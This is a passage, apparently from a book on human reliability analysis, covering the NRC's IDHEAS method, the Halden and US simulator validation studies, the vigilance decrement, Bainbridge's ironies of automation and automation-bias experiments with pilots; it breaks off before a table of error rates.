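In 2006 the NRC's commissioners asked for a single method, or for guidance on which method to use when. The staff responded with the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS). *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes the version that NRC staff use to assess events, inspection findings and requests to change a plant's licence.

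An analyst first identifies the critical tasks, which people must complete for the whole action to succeed. THERP analysts break a job into small steps, but the NRC advises IDHEAS analysts to start with the whole action as one task and divide it only where the conditions differ. The NRC believes that too many small tasks hide the context.

Each critical task can then fail in up to five ways:

- **Detection:** people do not notice a cue or gather the information they need.
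- **Understanding:** they have the information but form the wrong picture of the situation.
- **Decision:** they understand the situation but choose the wrong plan.
- **Action:** they have the right plan but carry it out wrongly.
- **Team coordination:** separate teams, such as the control room and workers elsewhere in the plant, fail to work together.

The analyst estimates each probability assuming that the earlier stages went well. At Three Mile Island, the operators saw the valve light and read it correctly, so an IDHEAS analyst would look for the failure in the understanding stage. The operators cut back the pumps because of that misunderstanding, so the analyst would not also count the action as a bad decision.

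### How IDHEAS combines the influencing factors

IDHEAS has 20 PSFs, which it calls performance influencing factors. Three of them set the base probability for each kind of failure: whether the information is available and reliable, how familiar the scenario is, and how complex the task is. If P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the probabilities that the tables give for these three factors, then:

base = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)

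The other 17 factors have weights. A weight is the error rate that researchers observed when the factor was present, divided by the rate when it was absent. The analyst adds the excess of each weight over 1 and multiplies the base by the result:

probability of one kind of failure = base × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] ÷ R

R is a recovery factor, which is 1 unless the analyst can justify crediting the crew with a chance to correct the error.

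Suppose that, for a failure of understanding, unreliable information contributes 0.02, an unfamiliar scenario 0.01 and complexity 0.005, giving a base of about 0.035. If poor training has a weight of 2 and a confusing display a weight of 3, the base rises fourfold, to 0.14. HEART and SPAR-H would multiply the two weights, raising the base sixfold, to 0.21.

If the same task has failure probabilities of 0.01 for detection, 0.005 for decision and 0.002 for action, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (0.861 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.998), or about 0.15. Nearly all of that comes from misunderstanding, which suggests that a designer should address misunderstanding first.

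The NRC gives no standard values for R. To use a value above 1, an analyst must show that the crew can still return to the point of failure, that some cue will reveal the error, that somebody is responsible for watching for that cue, and that enough time remains. The NRC also warns against counting recovery twice, because the error rates behind the tables come from people who already checked their own work or had a colleague check it.

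With NRC funding, Baweja and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory evaluated this way of combining factors. They reviewed older methods and interviewed eight people who had developed or studied them. None of the older methods gave three factors a separate mathematical role, and the interviewees saw no need for it. The team concluded that existing evidence neither supported the distinction nor ruled it out.

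The evidence on whether to add or multiply the effects of different factors is also mixed. Most interviewees said they multiplied because earlier methods had done so. Experiments on pairs of factors, such as heat and noise, generally found that the combined effect was about the sum of the two separate effects. HEART's developer knew of no consistent evidence that combined effects were larger than this, although HEART multiplies. But a developer of its nuclear version had seen some data in which several factors together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

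HEART and SPAR-H multiply their factors even though they treat them as independent, which is consistent if each factor raises the error rate by the same proportion regardless of the others. Baweja and colleagues' suggestion that addition suits independent factors and multiplication suits interacting ones therefore seems too simple. Researchers need experiments that vary several factors at once, and one interviewee proposed testing three at a time.

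Their clearest criticism is that the equation can produce a "probability" greater than 1. When they simulated many combinations of weights, this happened in between about 1 percent and nearly 50 percent of the scenarios, depending on the kind of failure. The simulation doesn't show how often it happens in real analyses, where few factors usually matter at once. But the equation has no counterpart to SPAR-H's correction, and its result passes 1 soonest for tasks that are already likely to fail. The weights would have to multiply a base probability of 0.035 by nearly 30 to pass 1, but a base of 0.3 by only a little over three.

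### Running out of time

A crew can do everything correctly and still finish too late. IDHEAS gives this its own term, Pₜ, the probability that the time the crew needs exceeds the time it has. If P꜀ is the chance of failing for any of the other reasons, the overall probability is:

HEP = 1 − (1 − P꜀)(1 − Pₜ)

Both times are uncertain, so the analyst estimates a range for each. The NRC cites a study that found that a lognormal curve best fits the time crews take, because most finish near the middle of the range and a few take much longer.

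Suppose crews need 20 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and have 30 minutes before the action becomes useless. If their times follow a lognormal distribution, about 4 percent would finish too late. With the earlier P꜀ of 0.15, the overall error probability is about 0.19. If a faulty instrument delays the first cue by five minutes, the crew has only 25 minutes. Even if the instrument misleads nobody, the chance of finishing late rises to 15 percent and the overall error probability to 0.28.

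The NRC keeps time pressure out of Pₜ, which assumes that people work at their normal pace. A crew can feel rushed even when it has plenty of time, and if that leads to mistakes, the analyst enters it as a weight in P꜀.

### When one failure changes the next task

A THERP analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence and applies a fixed formula, whereas an IDHEAS analyst has to specify what the first failure changed. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) describes three kinds of dependence. In consequential dependence, the first failure alters the conditions for the next task, for example by using up time. In cognitive dependence, both tasks rely on the same procedure or understanding of the plant. In resource-sharing dependence, they compete for the same staff, tools, water or electricity.

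The analyst first checks whether the two failures are unrelated or whether the first makes the second certain. If neither is true, the analyst can do a quick screening, adding a tabulated probability for each link that applies. The analyst can follow or replace the screening with a detailed analysis, which involves changing the second task's PSFs, time limits or list of critical tasks and recalculating its error probability.

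A crew that wrongly concludes that the reactor has too much water may later fail to start a backup water supply. A THERP analyst might simply call this high dependence. An IDHEAS analyst would record that the same mistaken belief affects both actions and ask whether any new signal could correct it. The IDHEAS analysis gives a designer something specific to fix, though two analysts could still disagree about how much to raise the probability of the later failure.

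Whaley and colleagues had already interpreted dependence in SPAR-H as a wrong mindset that persists from one action to the next. They said misleading feedback, masked symptoms or a resemblance to a familiar event could cause this mindset. They considered dependence between large, separate actions the exception, and asked analysts to justify assuming it.

Kichline and colleagues count only increases in the second error probability, but Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, also allow it to fall. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. When an analyst learns that one task succeeded or failed, the network updates the probabilities of that task's causes, and then the chance of error on other tasks that share those causes.

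In Cheng and colleagues' example, operators must open steam valves by hand after a plant loses all its AC power. Stress and poor teamwork can lead them to miscommunicate while following the procedure and to work on the wrong component when they reach the valves. Before the first task, the network estimates a 33.3 percent chance that stress is harming the crew and a 43.8 percent chance that teamwork is poor. If the crew communicates successfully, those estimates fall to 32.3 and 43.0 percent, and the probability of working on the wrong component falls by about 2 percent, from 0.0004566 to 0.0004468.

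That fall is too large because they did not divide by the probability of the evidence, as Bayes' rule requires. The evidence here is that the crew communicates successfully, and the table implies a probability of 0.987 for that. The correct figures are 32.7 percent for stress and 43.6 percent for teamwork, and the probability of the valve error would fall by roughly 1 percent.

A failure would be much stronger evidence, because failures are rare. The same table implies that a crew that miscommunicated would have a 79 percent chance of harmful stress and a 60 percent chance of poor teamwork. The network would then raise the estimates for every later task that depends on those factors, and an analyst could trace each increase to its cause. The results still depend on the table of conditional probabilities, so a network shows where assumptions enter the calculation but does not make those assumptions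 more accurate.

### The data behind IDHEAS and the changes since 2025

Swain asked in 1963 for a large bank of human error rates. The nearest thing the NRC has built is the set of 27 tables in Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra's 2020 draft, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*. The first 20 tables cover one PSF each, and the others cover subjects such as the lowest error rates people achieve, combinations of factors, completion times, dependence and recovery. The entries come from plant operations and simulators, other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgement.

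This mixture raises Swain's old worry about applying laboratory error rates to real work. The weights are probably safer to use than the base probabilities, because each weight is one error rate divided by another, and an exaggeration that inflates both rates by the same factor cancels out.

The NRC released the database in January 2025 as *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (2025) and published *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* (2025) in July. In November, a Federal Register notice, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (2025), opened the dependence guidance to public comment until 26 January 2026. The equations for combining factors are those in the October 2022 edition, which the agency's website still listed in September 2026.

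### Why "first" and "second generation" are disputed labels

Writers on human reliability analysis (HRA) often sort its methods into generations. THERP and HEART usually count as first-generation, and CREAM and ATHEANA as second-generation because they pay more attention to thinking and context. Baweja and colleagues reserve "third generation" for methods that simulate an accident as it unfolds, although the label covers Bayesian networks elsewhere in the same evaluation.

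SPAR-H is hard to classify as first- or second-generation. Its developers started from a model of how people process information, which suggests the second generation, but the calculation multiplies a nominal value by PSFs, and they calibrated the nominal values against THERP. CREAM's extended version also multiplies, and THERP had adjustments for stress, experience and dependence from the start. Dates don't settle the matter either, since SPAR-H appeared seven years after CREAM. In 1992 the Electric Power Research Institute, the American electricity industry's research body, published a decision-tree method that listed misleading information as a separate cause of error, several years before ATHEANA.

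The labels also imply that later methods predict better. Only comparisons with what crews actually do can show whether that is true.

### Representing a person who believes a false indication

When a pressure sensor sticks, the display can keep showing a normal value while the real pressure falls. The crew can then read the number correctly and have no reason to doubt it.

HEART and SPAR-H can raise the estimated probability of error in this case, but they do not represent what the crew believes or what it will do as a result. SPAR-H puts missing and misleading instruments in the same category, with the same multiplier, even though a blank display might send an operator to look for another source and a believable number gives them a reason to stop looking. CREAM comes somewhat closer because faulty diagnosis is one of its 13 failure types, but it has no step for working out which false diagnosis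 a particular reading would produce.

IDHEAS can represent a crew misled by a stuck sensor. The crew detects the reading, the unreliable information raises the chance that they misunderstand the situation, and the dependence analysis accounts for the effect of that misunderstanding on later tasks. Under the method's conditions for recovery, an analyst cannot credit the crew with correcting the error if no cue would reveal it. ATHEANA represents the case most directly, because its analysts look for the stuck sensor first and then ask what a sensible crew would do if it trusted the reading. The 1992 decision trees can also represent it, although one person interviewed about them said their probabilities had no real basis.

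These methods can account for the false reading only if an analyst thinks of it first. An analyst who assumes a sensor will either work or visibly fail would leave out the stuck reading, much as Scaled's engineers left out the pilot's error.

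## How well the estimates match what people do

To test a human error probability (HEP), researchers have to compare it with an observed error rate. For most tasks in a nuclear plant, people fail so rarely that the comparison would take thousands of trials.

As with Sandia's weapons, showing that a failure rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. The figure comes from the chance of seeing no errors in n independent attempts, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true rate is p. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.001, researchers need a run of successes so long that a rate of 0.001 would produce it only 5 percent of the time:

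0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

If one crew fails, the requirement rises to about 4,740 attempts. Researchers cannot reach these totals by running a few crews through the same accident hundreds of times, because the crews would learn it.

A large simulator experiment might have 14 crews. If all 14 succeed, the result rules out only failure rates above 19 percent. The chance of all 14 succeeding would be 99 percent if the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 and 87 percent if it were 1 in 100, so the experiment could hardly distinguish two estimates that differ tenfold. Researchers have worked around this by asking analysts to estimate error rates that long records had already established, and by giving crews tasks hard enough that many would fail.

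### Estimates against known error rates

Barry Kirwan, Richard Kennedy and Sally Taylor-Adams published a validation study in *Applied Ergonomics* in 1997. Thirty practising analysts each estimated the HEPs of 30 tasks whose real error rates the researchers knew. Ten analysts used THERP, ten used HEART, and ten used JHEDI, a quick method from the British nuclear reprocessing industry.

About 72 percent of the estimates fell within a factor of ten of the real rate, and no method was clearly better than the others. That is a generous standard, since any estimate from 0.001 to 0.1 counts as within range for a task with a true rate of 0.01. The correlations are better evidence that the methods work. For 23 of the 30 analysts, the estimates had a statistically significant positive correlation with the real rates, which would not be possible if an analyst gave every task the same middling number.

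The study tested only the last phase of a human reliability analysis (HRA), because the analysts received a list of tasks and did not have to identify the possible errors. *Validating THERP* later assessed what a full-scale validation of that method would involve.

### Fourteen crews in the Halden simulator

Most earlier benchmarks compared methods with one another, as Boring, Forester and colleagues point out, and two methods can agree while both are wrong. The International HRA Empirical Study (NRC, 2014) compared predictions with what crews did in a full-scale control room simulator at Halden in Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts, nearly all using different methods, predicted how licensed operators would perform. The staff who analysed the crews' performance did not see the predictions, and the assessors reviewed the predictions before seeing the crews' results.

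The four scenarios covered two failures involving the steam generators, in which hot water from the reactor heats separate water to make steam. Each failure had a standard version and one with extra faults. The first failure was a broken tube inside a generator. The crew had to find and isolate the damaged generator, then cool the reactor and lower its pressure. The second was a loss of the generators' water supply. If the crew could not restore it, they had to cool the reactor directly by opening relief valves and pumping water in, which operators call "bleed and feed".

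| Task | Crews that failed |
|---|---|
| Shut off a leaking valve within five minutes, with its indicator showing "closed" | 7 of 7 |
| Start bleed and feed before the generators run dry, with two of three level gauges stuck | 7 of 10 |
| Find and isolate the damaged generator, with a broken steam line and no radiation signal | 7 of 14 |
| Lower the reactor pressure, with extra faults | 2 of 14 |
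| Lower the reactor pressure, standard version | 1 of 14 |
| Find and isolate the damaged generator, standard version | 1 of 14 |
| Cool the reactor, standard version | 1 of 14 |
| Cool the reactor, with extra faults | 0 of 14 |
| Stop the emergency water injection | 0 of 14 |
| Start bleed and feed before the generators run dry, with working gauges | 0 of 10 |
| Shut off the leaking valve within five minutes, with its indicator showing "open" | 0 of 7 |
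| Start bleed and feed within 25 minutes of the generators running dry, after missing the earlier deadline | 0 of 7 |

The leaking valve closely resembles the one at Three Mile Island. All seven crews whose indicator showed "closed" missed the leak, and all seven whose indicator showed "open" dealt with it. If seven of the 14 crews were going to fail whatever the indicator showed, the chance that all seven would be in the "closed" group is 1 in 3,432. But the crews had only five minutes, and clearer signs of the leak would have appeared later. Many of the study's deadlines were stricter than those in an ordinary probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), so a failure in the table does not mean the crew would have damaged a real reactor.

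Even after the assessors set aside the highest and lowest estimate for each task, the analysts' remaining predictions differed by up to a factor of about 100 for the broken tube and about ten for the lost water supply. The estimates for the water supply may have been closer together because the teams had already seen the results for the broken tube. No method was consistently high or low, and the same method could give one of the highest estimates for one task and one of the lowest for another.

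The predictions were better at separating hard tasks from easy ones. Taken together, they ranked the four hardest tube-rupture tasks correctly but barely distinguished among the five easier ones. The reference order depended partly on judgement, because the researchers considered near misses and visible difficulties as well as failures. Individual teams often disagreed about the order. Some teams' HEPs for tasks that nobody failed and tasks that most crews failed differed by less than a factor of ten.

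Many teams also underestimated the hardest tasks. Even a small experiment gives fairly strong evidence of this, because seven failures in ten attempts would be very unlikely if the HEP were 0.1. The NRC traced some of the optimism to analysts who assumed that a crew has little thinking left to do once it is in the right emergency procedure, whereas crews in the simulator had to keep interpreting the plant's condition as they followed the steps. Other teams correctly identified what would make a task difficult but did not raise the HEP accordingly. Methods for finding ways a crew could be misled, such as ATHEANA, produced more detailed accounts of what might go wrong, but their HEPs were not necessarily closer to the simulator results.

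### Seven crews that recovered

The stuck gauges led to a clear error in the predictions. The procedure told crews to start bleed and feed when the water level in two generators fell below 12 percent. Two of the three gauges stayed above that mark however low the real level fell, so a crew that followed the instruction literally would never start. Seven crews missed the first deadline, but all of them started bleed and feed between 4 and 24 minutes after the generators ran dry.

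Most of the analysts had expected one failure to make the next more likely and used a version of THERP's dependence formulas. Many of their estimates for the second deadline were too high. At THERP's high level of dependence, each crew that failed the first time would have at least a 50 percent chance of failing again, and the chance of all seven meeting the second deadline would be less than 1 percent.

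The formulas could not represent what happened in the meantime. After the generators emptied, their level readings became flat lines at different heights, which made it easier to see that the gauges had failed. Some crews had also been trying to restore the water supply with another pump, and that competing task ended when the pump stopped. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) suggests that this may be negative dependence, in which failing at one task makes success at the next more likely. None of the analysis teams had allowed for it, which is normal practice. The NRC concluded that analysts should study how information and plant conditions change, and rely less on whether the same crew is working in the same place.

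### Several teams using the same method

In 2006 the NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* named two frequent criticisms of HRA, that practitioners treated human performance inconsistently and that different methods made different assumptions. The Halden study could not easily separate these problems because SPAR-H was the only method that two teams used. One SPAR-H team treated misleading instruments as a source of complexity, while the other treated the same instruments as a fault in the interface, which carries a much larger maximum multiplier. With the SPAR-H values for a moderately complex problem and a misleading instrument, that choice alone changes the diagnosis error probability from 0.02 to 0.5.

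A second study gave each method to at least two teams. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) reports how nine teams predicted the performance of four crews at an American plant. Two teams used SPAR-H, two used ATHEANA and two used ASEP, a simplified form of THERP. The other three used versions of the Electric Power Research Institute's decision trees. Unlike the Halden analysts, the teams could visit the plant, watch a crew train and interview the instructors.

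Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014), in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, give the failures for the four tasks on which the researchers collected data:

| Task | Crews that failed |
|---|---|
| Stop the reactor's coolant pumps and start a backup pump before the seals overheat, during many other alarms | 4 of 4 |
| Isolate a generator with a broken tube while the incoming water hides the leak | 3 of 4 |
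| Start bleed and feed within 45 minutes, although a flow indicator falsely suggests that the generators are receiving water | 0 of 4 |
| Isolate a generator with a broken tube, with no other faults | 0 of 3 |

The teams generally predicted higher failure probabilities for harder tasks, as they should have, although some reversed the two hardest. Many again underestimated the failure probability for the hardest task. Teams using the same method usually came within about a factor of ten of each other. ASEP, ATHEANA and the decision trees gave somewhat more consistent results than SPAR-H, but with two or three teams per method, that difference could easily be due to chance.

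All nine teams rated the standard tube rupture as the easiest task, but their estimates for it varied by a factor of about 1,000. Liao and colleagues suggest that analysts have no agreed baseline for the error rate under generally good conditions. All three crews that attempted the task succeeded, but that result rules out only failure rates above 63 percent, so it can't show which estimates were right. Ordinary PRAs contain many more tasks of this kind than tasks that most crews fail, so their HEPs often fall in the range where analysts disagree most and experiments provide the least information.

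The NRC also found several cases in which teams reached similar totals for different reasons, which makes their agreement less reassuring. For the task with the false flow indicator, one ASEP team attributed most of the risk to carrying out the actions and little to working out what was wrong. A designer who relied on that analysis might improve the controls, even though the more obvious danger was that the crew would believe the indicator. An analyst who reached the same total with the opposite breakdown would recommend a better flow measurement.

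Teams using the same method differed over how finely to divide a task, how long it would take and when to give credit for recovery. Interviews with the instructors were meant to help, but they added some variation because teams came away with different impressions. The estimates across all the methods were still closer together than in the Halden study, but the NRC could not determine why. The visits and familiarity with American crews may have helped, as may the fact that most of the analysts already knew the Halden results.

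The two studies tested only a small part of the field. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, found 72 possible human reliability tools and acronyms in a literature review and excluded 37 of them from further investigation.

### What training records can add

Operators train in simulators throughout their careers, so training could provide data on far more attempts than special experiments do. The NRC developed SACADA with the South Texas Project plant, whose simulator also hosted the US study. SACADA gives instructors a standard way to record the conditions of each exercise, whether the crew performed each part satisfactorily and what went wrong. In South Korea, the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute developed HuREX, a framework for identifying errors and opportunities for error in simulator records. Both can supply the count of attempts that Rigby wanted.

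Suppose ten crews at a plant each perform a procedure step six times a year in simulator training. One plant would need about 50 years to collect 2,995 attempts, but 50 plants could collect them in one year. The step would have to be similar enough at all 50 plants to count as the same task, and crews would have to behave in training roughly as they do at work. Crews expect trouble in a simulator, which probably makes them quicker to notice it. These attempts would also be of little use for predicting how crews handle an accident with an unusual combination of faults, which instructors might run only a few times.

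In *Informing HRA by Empirical Data*, Bye (2018) asked whether data could replace HRA methods altogether. For common steps, error counts could replace much of the judgement behind the nominal HEPs, but an analyst would still need a method for applying them to conditions nobody had recorded. The NRC's release of IDHEAS-DATA in 2025 made more of the existing evidence available, but Yang and Park's 2026 dependence estimates show how quickly the number of cases shrinks when researchers look at failures that follow other failures.

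### The objection to counting errors

Some researchers doubt that errors are the right thing to count, so more data would not satisfy them. Erik Hollnagel questioned in 1983 whether human error exists as a distinct phenomenon, 15 years before he published CREAM. According to Read and colleagues, he and René Amalberti later argued that people use "human error" to mean a cause, an event or the harm that follows, and confuse the three. Sidney Dekker holds that investigators need to explain an error and cannot use it as the explanation. In this view, people act sensibly given what they know and want at the time, and others call the act an error after it turns out badly.

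The share of contributing conditions attributed to human error depends heavily on how the person classifying them defines it. *Human Reliability Analysis* (Adhikari, Bayley and colleagues, 2009) reports a survey that found 172 contributing conditions in 61 cases of drinking water failure. The researchers attributed 65 of the conditions to human error and 62 to hidden design faults. Human error therefore accounts for 38 percent of the conditions, or 74 percent if designers' errors are included. Read and colleagues complain that most error methods concentrate on operators, drivers and pilots, and overlook the decisions of managers and designers.

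The critics also argue that successes and failures come from the same behaviour. The results from the Halden crews with the stuck gauges support this, because the count of three successes and seven failures is misleading about which crews understood the plant. Only one of the three successful crews recognised that the readings were false and acted in time. The other two unintentionally let the reactor pressure rise until it met a separate condition for starting bleed and feed. Two of the seven crews that failed had suspected the gauges but were working hard to restore the normal water supply.

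HRA analysts can answer part of this objection. They define failure before the task begins, so hindsight does not determine the result, although they still have to choose the boundary between success and failure. Their definition assigns no blame. An HEP also applies to a task under particular conditions. In the case of the leaking valve, an analyst would give the same operators an error probability near 1 with the false indicator and a much lower one with the correct indicator, which would suggest that the problem lay in the equipment.

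A risk calculation also needs some estimate of how likely people are to fail. If engineers leave it out, they in effect set that chance to zero, as Scaled's engineers did with the early unlocking of the feather. HRA also accounts for some of the ways people save a system. When a pump breaks and the crew has to start another, an HEP of 0.01 means the crew will prevent the accident 99 times in 100.

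However, analysts usually give this credit only for actions they have thought of in advance, and the seven recoveries at Halden suggest that they can give too little. The critics' complaint about managers and designers also still applies, because an analyst can record that a procedure is poor without asking why the company kept it. An organisation that wants to know how its budgets or staffing create such conditions needs a broader method, but that method will not by itself give the probability that an operator opens a valve in time.

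### Which uses the evidence supports

Adhikari and colleagues distinguish between using HRA to judge whether a system is safe enough and using it to improve the system. They think HRA has the most effect when used for improvement, and the test results also support that use.

Analysts can use the estimates to rank weak points when the gaps between the true error rates are large. If the estimation errors in Kirwan's study followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with 72 percent of estimates within a factor of ten, an analyst would put two tasks in the wrong order about 6 percent of the time when their true error rates differed by a factor of 100. That would rise to 22 percent for a factor of ten and 41 percent for a factor of two, which is close to chance. These figures assume that the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. If an analyst overestimates both error rates for the same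 reason, the order will be more reliable.

The evidence also gives some support for using HEPs to compare two designs. Most of the Halden analyses gave a much higher HEP when the leaking valve's indicator was false than when it was correct, so they would have led a designer to the better display, though they tended to underestimate how much better it was. Before acting on such a comparison, a designer should check the analyst's reasons against what operators say and do in a simulator, because the US teams sometimes agreed on a number but disagreed about the cause of the error.

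The evidence does not support using a single HEP to decide whether a plant meets a strict limit. Suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 years and the limit for the resulting damage is once in 100,000 years. With an HEP of 0.003, the expected rate is three in a million years and the plant passes. With an HEP of 0.03, it is three in 100,000 years and the plant fails. Two competent teams using the same method could differ by that much. A regulator could still use the calculation to check whether the plant would pass across the whole plausible range of HEPs.

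Regulators sometimes assume that a particular method is cautious and use its results as an upper bound. The NRC warned against this because no method in the Halden study was consistently pessimistic. Assigning a high failure probability directly is safer, but even the screening value of 0.5 that Kelly and Boring suggest would have been too low for the valve that all seven crews missed and the pumps that all four American crews failed to manage in time. For tasks in which an instrument misleads the crew or alarms hide the problem, an analyst who wants an upper bound has to start with a probability of 1.

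## Why people miss the failures of automated aids

The Halden crews who believed a false "closed" indicator had five minutes to find the leak. People who supervise automated systems often have far longer and still miss failures. Researchers began studying why during the Second World War, with people who only had to watch a screen and report what they saw.

### Mackworth's clock

British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching for blips from German submarines. They had extensive training and strong reasons to care, but they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection* (National Academies Press). In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth, of the Cambridge group that ran the fatigue experiments, to find out why.

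*Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) describes the test Mackworth devised. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white surface, one step every second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred steps, and the observer had to report each skip. Some observers watched for an hour and some for two.

People watching for rare signals detect fewer of them as time passes, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. During a two-hour watch, detections fell by about 10 percent after the first half hour and then declined more slowly. *The vigilance decrement*, a 2025 review, reproduces curves from three early laboratories. In the one with the highest detection rate, detections fell from about 85 to 75 percent, so the human error probability (HEP) for missing a signal rose from about 0.15 to 0.25. In the other two, detections fell from around 70 percent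 to just over 50.

Mackworth also tried to prevent this decline in performance. A half-hour break restored performance completely. In another version of the experiment, people who were waiting for a telephone message while they watched did worse overall, but they improved sharply when the call came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Telling people to expect extra signals when an aircraft on a second display entered a "danger zone" had no effect.

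A person who misses more signals may have become worse at telling them from ordinary events. The person may also have become more cautious about reporting them, or may have stopped looking for a moment. Researchers separate the first two possibilities by counting false alarms as well as correct detections, which they call hits:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose hits fall from 85 to 75 percent. If false alarms also fall, from 2 to 1 percent, sensitivity hardly changes (3.1 to 3.0), so the observer has mainly become more cautious. If false alarms stay at 2 percent, sensitivity drops to 2.7. The two cases differ by one false alarm per hundred ordinary events, and many experiments record too few false alarms to tell them apart.

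Researchers have long disagreed about why people miss more signals the longer they keep watch. Reviewers in the 1970s mostly blamed caution, meaning that people become less willing to report a signal. In 1995 Judi See and colleagues pooled 42 studies and found lower sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from noise, in the great majority of conditions. Later critics argued that a shortage of false alarms can make caution look like lost sensitivity. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues report that recent studies most consistently find greater caution and lapses of attention.

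Growing caution about reporting signals can be sensible. Observers tend to start a watch expecting too many signals, then adjust as they learn how rare signals are. Someone who supervises a reliable machine likewise learns that its failures are rare.

### Whether the decline appears at work

Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, called the decline "more presumed than established". Few of the 37 laboratory studies of simple visual signals he pooled had properly measured how well people could detect the signal before the watch began. For stationary signals, such as a spot of light, he found that detection fell slightly, with almost all of the loss in the first 35 minutes. Moving signals, such as Mackworth's pointer, produced larger losses, which he attributed partly to tired eyes.

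Laboratory volunteers also know that a missed signal will hurt nobody. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found only four earlier studies of real work. One was a brief early report that radar operators' performance declined after 30 to 45 minutes. A later study of 16 radar operators found no decline, and baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour did as well as those who worked for 20 minutes. In Norwegian breast screening, readers found about 5 percent fewer cancers after 100 cases, but their false alarms also fell by 19 percent.

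Taylor-Phillips and her colleagues studied 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. They found no significant fall in cancer detection as the readers went through 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. Over the same stretch, the readers sped up from 74 seconds per woman to 55, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7 percent to 3.2 percent.

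The result is consistent with a small, slow decline, but not with one as steep as the decline in Mackworth's first half hour. The estimated odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 for every five additional women, which compounds to a fall of about 4 percent over 100 women. That is close to the Norwegian figure, and the confidence interval runs from an 11 percent fall to a 2 percent rise.

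Rarity does not explain the difference, since about 1 percent of the women had a cancer that screening found or that appeared within three years, and Mackworth's pointer skipped about 1 percent of its steps. But a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides, and readers set their own pace and take breaks when they choose, while Mackworth's observers had one second to see each skip. The psychologist Donald Broadbent had concluded by 1971 that there is no decline when signals stay in view.

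A person supervising automation may have to notice a lasting signal, such as a warning light that stays on, or a brief one, such as a jump in a reading. The first resembles the mammogram, and the second resembles the clock. *The dangers of occupational vigilance* finds that vigilance declines across many kinds of work but notes that the evidence still relies heavily on laboratory simulations.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

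Automation was supposed to relieve people of tasks that they did badly. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that it could leave them with a job that was harder than the original one. Her main examples were industrial plants in which a computer ran the process and an operator took over when something went wrong. The argument has four premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify. The operator keeps the rest, including the abnormal conditions that nobody could reduce to rules.
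2. Handling those conditions takes unusual skill, but skill and knowledge fade when people don't use them.
3. An operator who has not been controlling the process lacks a current picture of it. Operators of manual plants often arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over so that they could build one.
4. Between emergencies, the operator has to watch for rare failures, which people cannot do effectively for more than about half an hour.

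Better automation can leave the operator less prepared to take over. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would get the least practice.

Her evidence for the loss of skill was indirect. She cited studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level, while inexperienced ones made it swing above and below the target. She inferred that an expert who had only monitored for a long time would become like a novice, but those studies did not follow experts as they lost practice. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, cites later reports of pilots losing skill in this way.

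The fourth premise relies on Mackworth and is too broad, given the results from breast screening. But Bainbridge had another reason to doubt human monitoring, which applies even to someone who never gets bored. When a computer weighs more information than a person can, and does it faster, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for judging the result.

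Roscoe calls the idea that machines should monitor people, instead of the reverse, a cornerstone of modern design. Bainbridge also wanted alarms for rare events, but she asked who would notice when the alarm system failed. Requiring operators to write down readings would not guarantee that they notice a failure, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for its effects until it can correct no further. The operator then takes over late, when the plant is already in a bad state.

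Endsley cites a study that found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand or work with the automation. This shows that the problem occurs outside the laboratory. It cannot show whether automation made flying more dangerous without the number of flights and the number of accidents that automation prevented. Bainbridge's argument does not depend on the answer, because an automated system could have fewer accidents overall and still leave its operators worse at handling the ones that remain.

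### The flight-simulator experiments

In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues measured what happens when an aid fails while the correct information is still in front of the user. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes their best-known experiment, in which 80 students carried out a simple simulated flight. Half had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do, and the other half had only the instruments. The students knew that the aid could be wrong, whereas the instruments were always right.

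Students made an error of omission when they failed to respond to an event that the aid had not warned them about. They made an error of commission when they followed a recommendation from the aid that the instruments contradicted.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers ran a related experiment with professional pilots who flew "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. One of the commission events was a false engine-fire message. The approximate error rates were:

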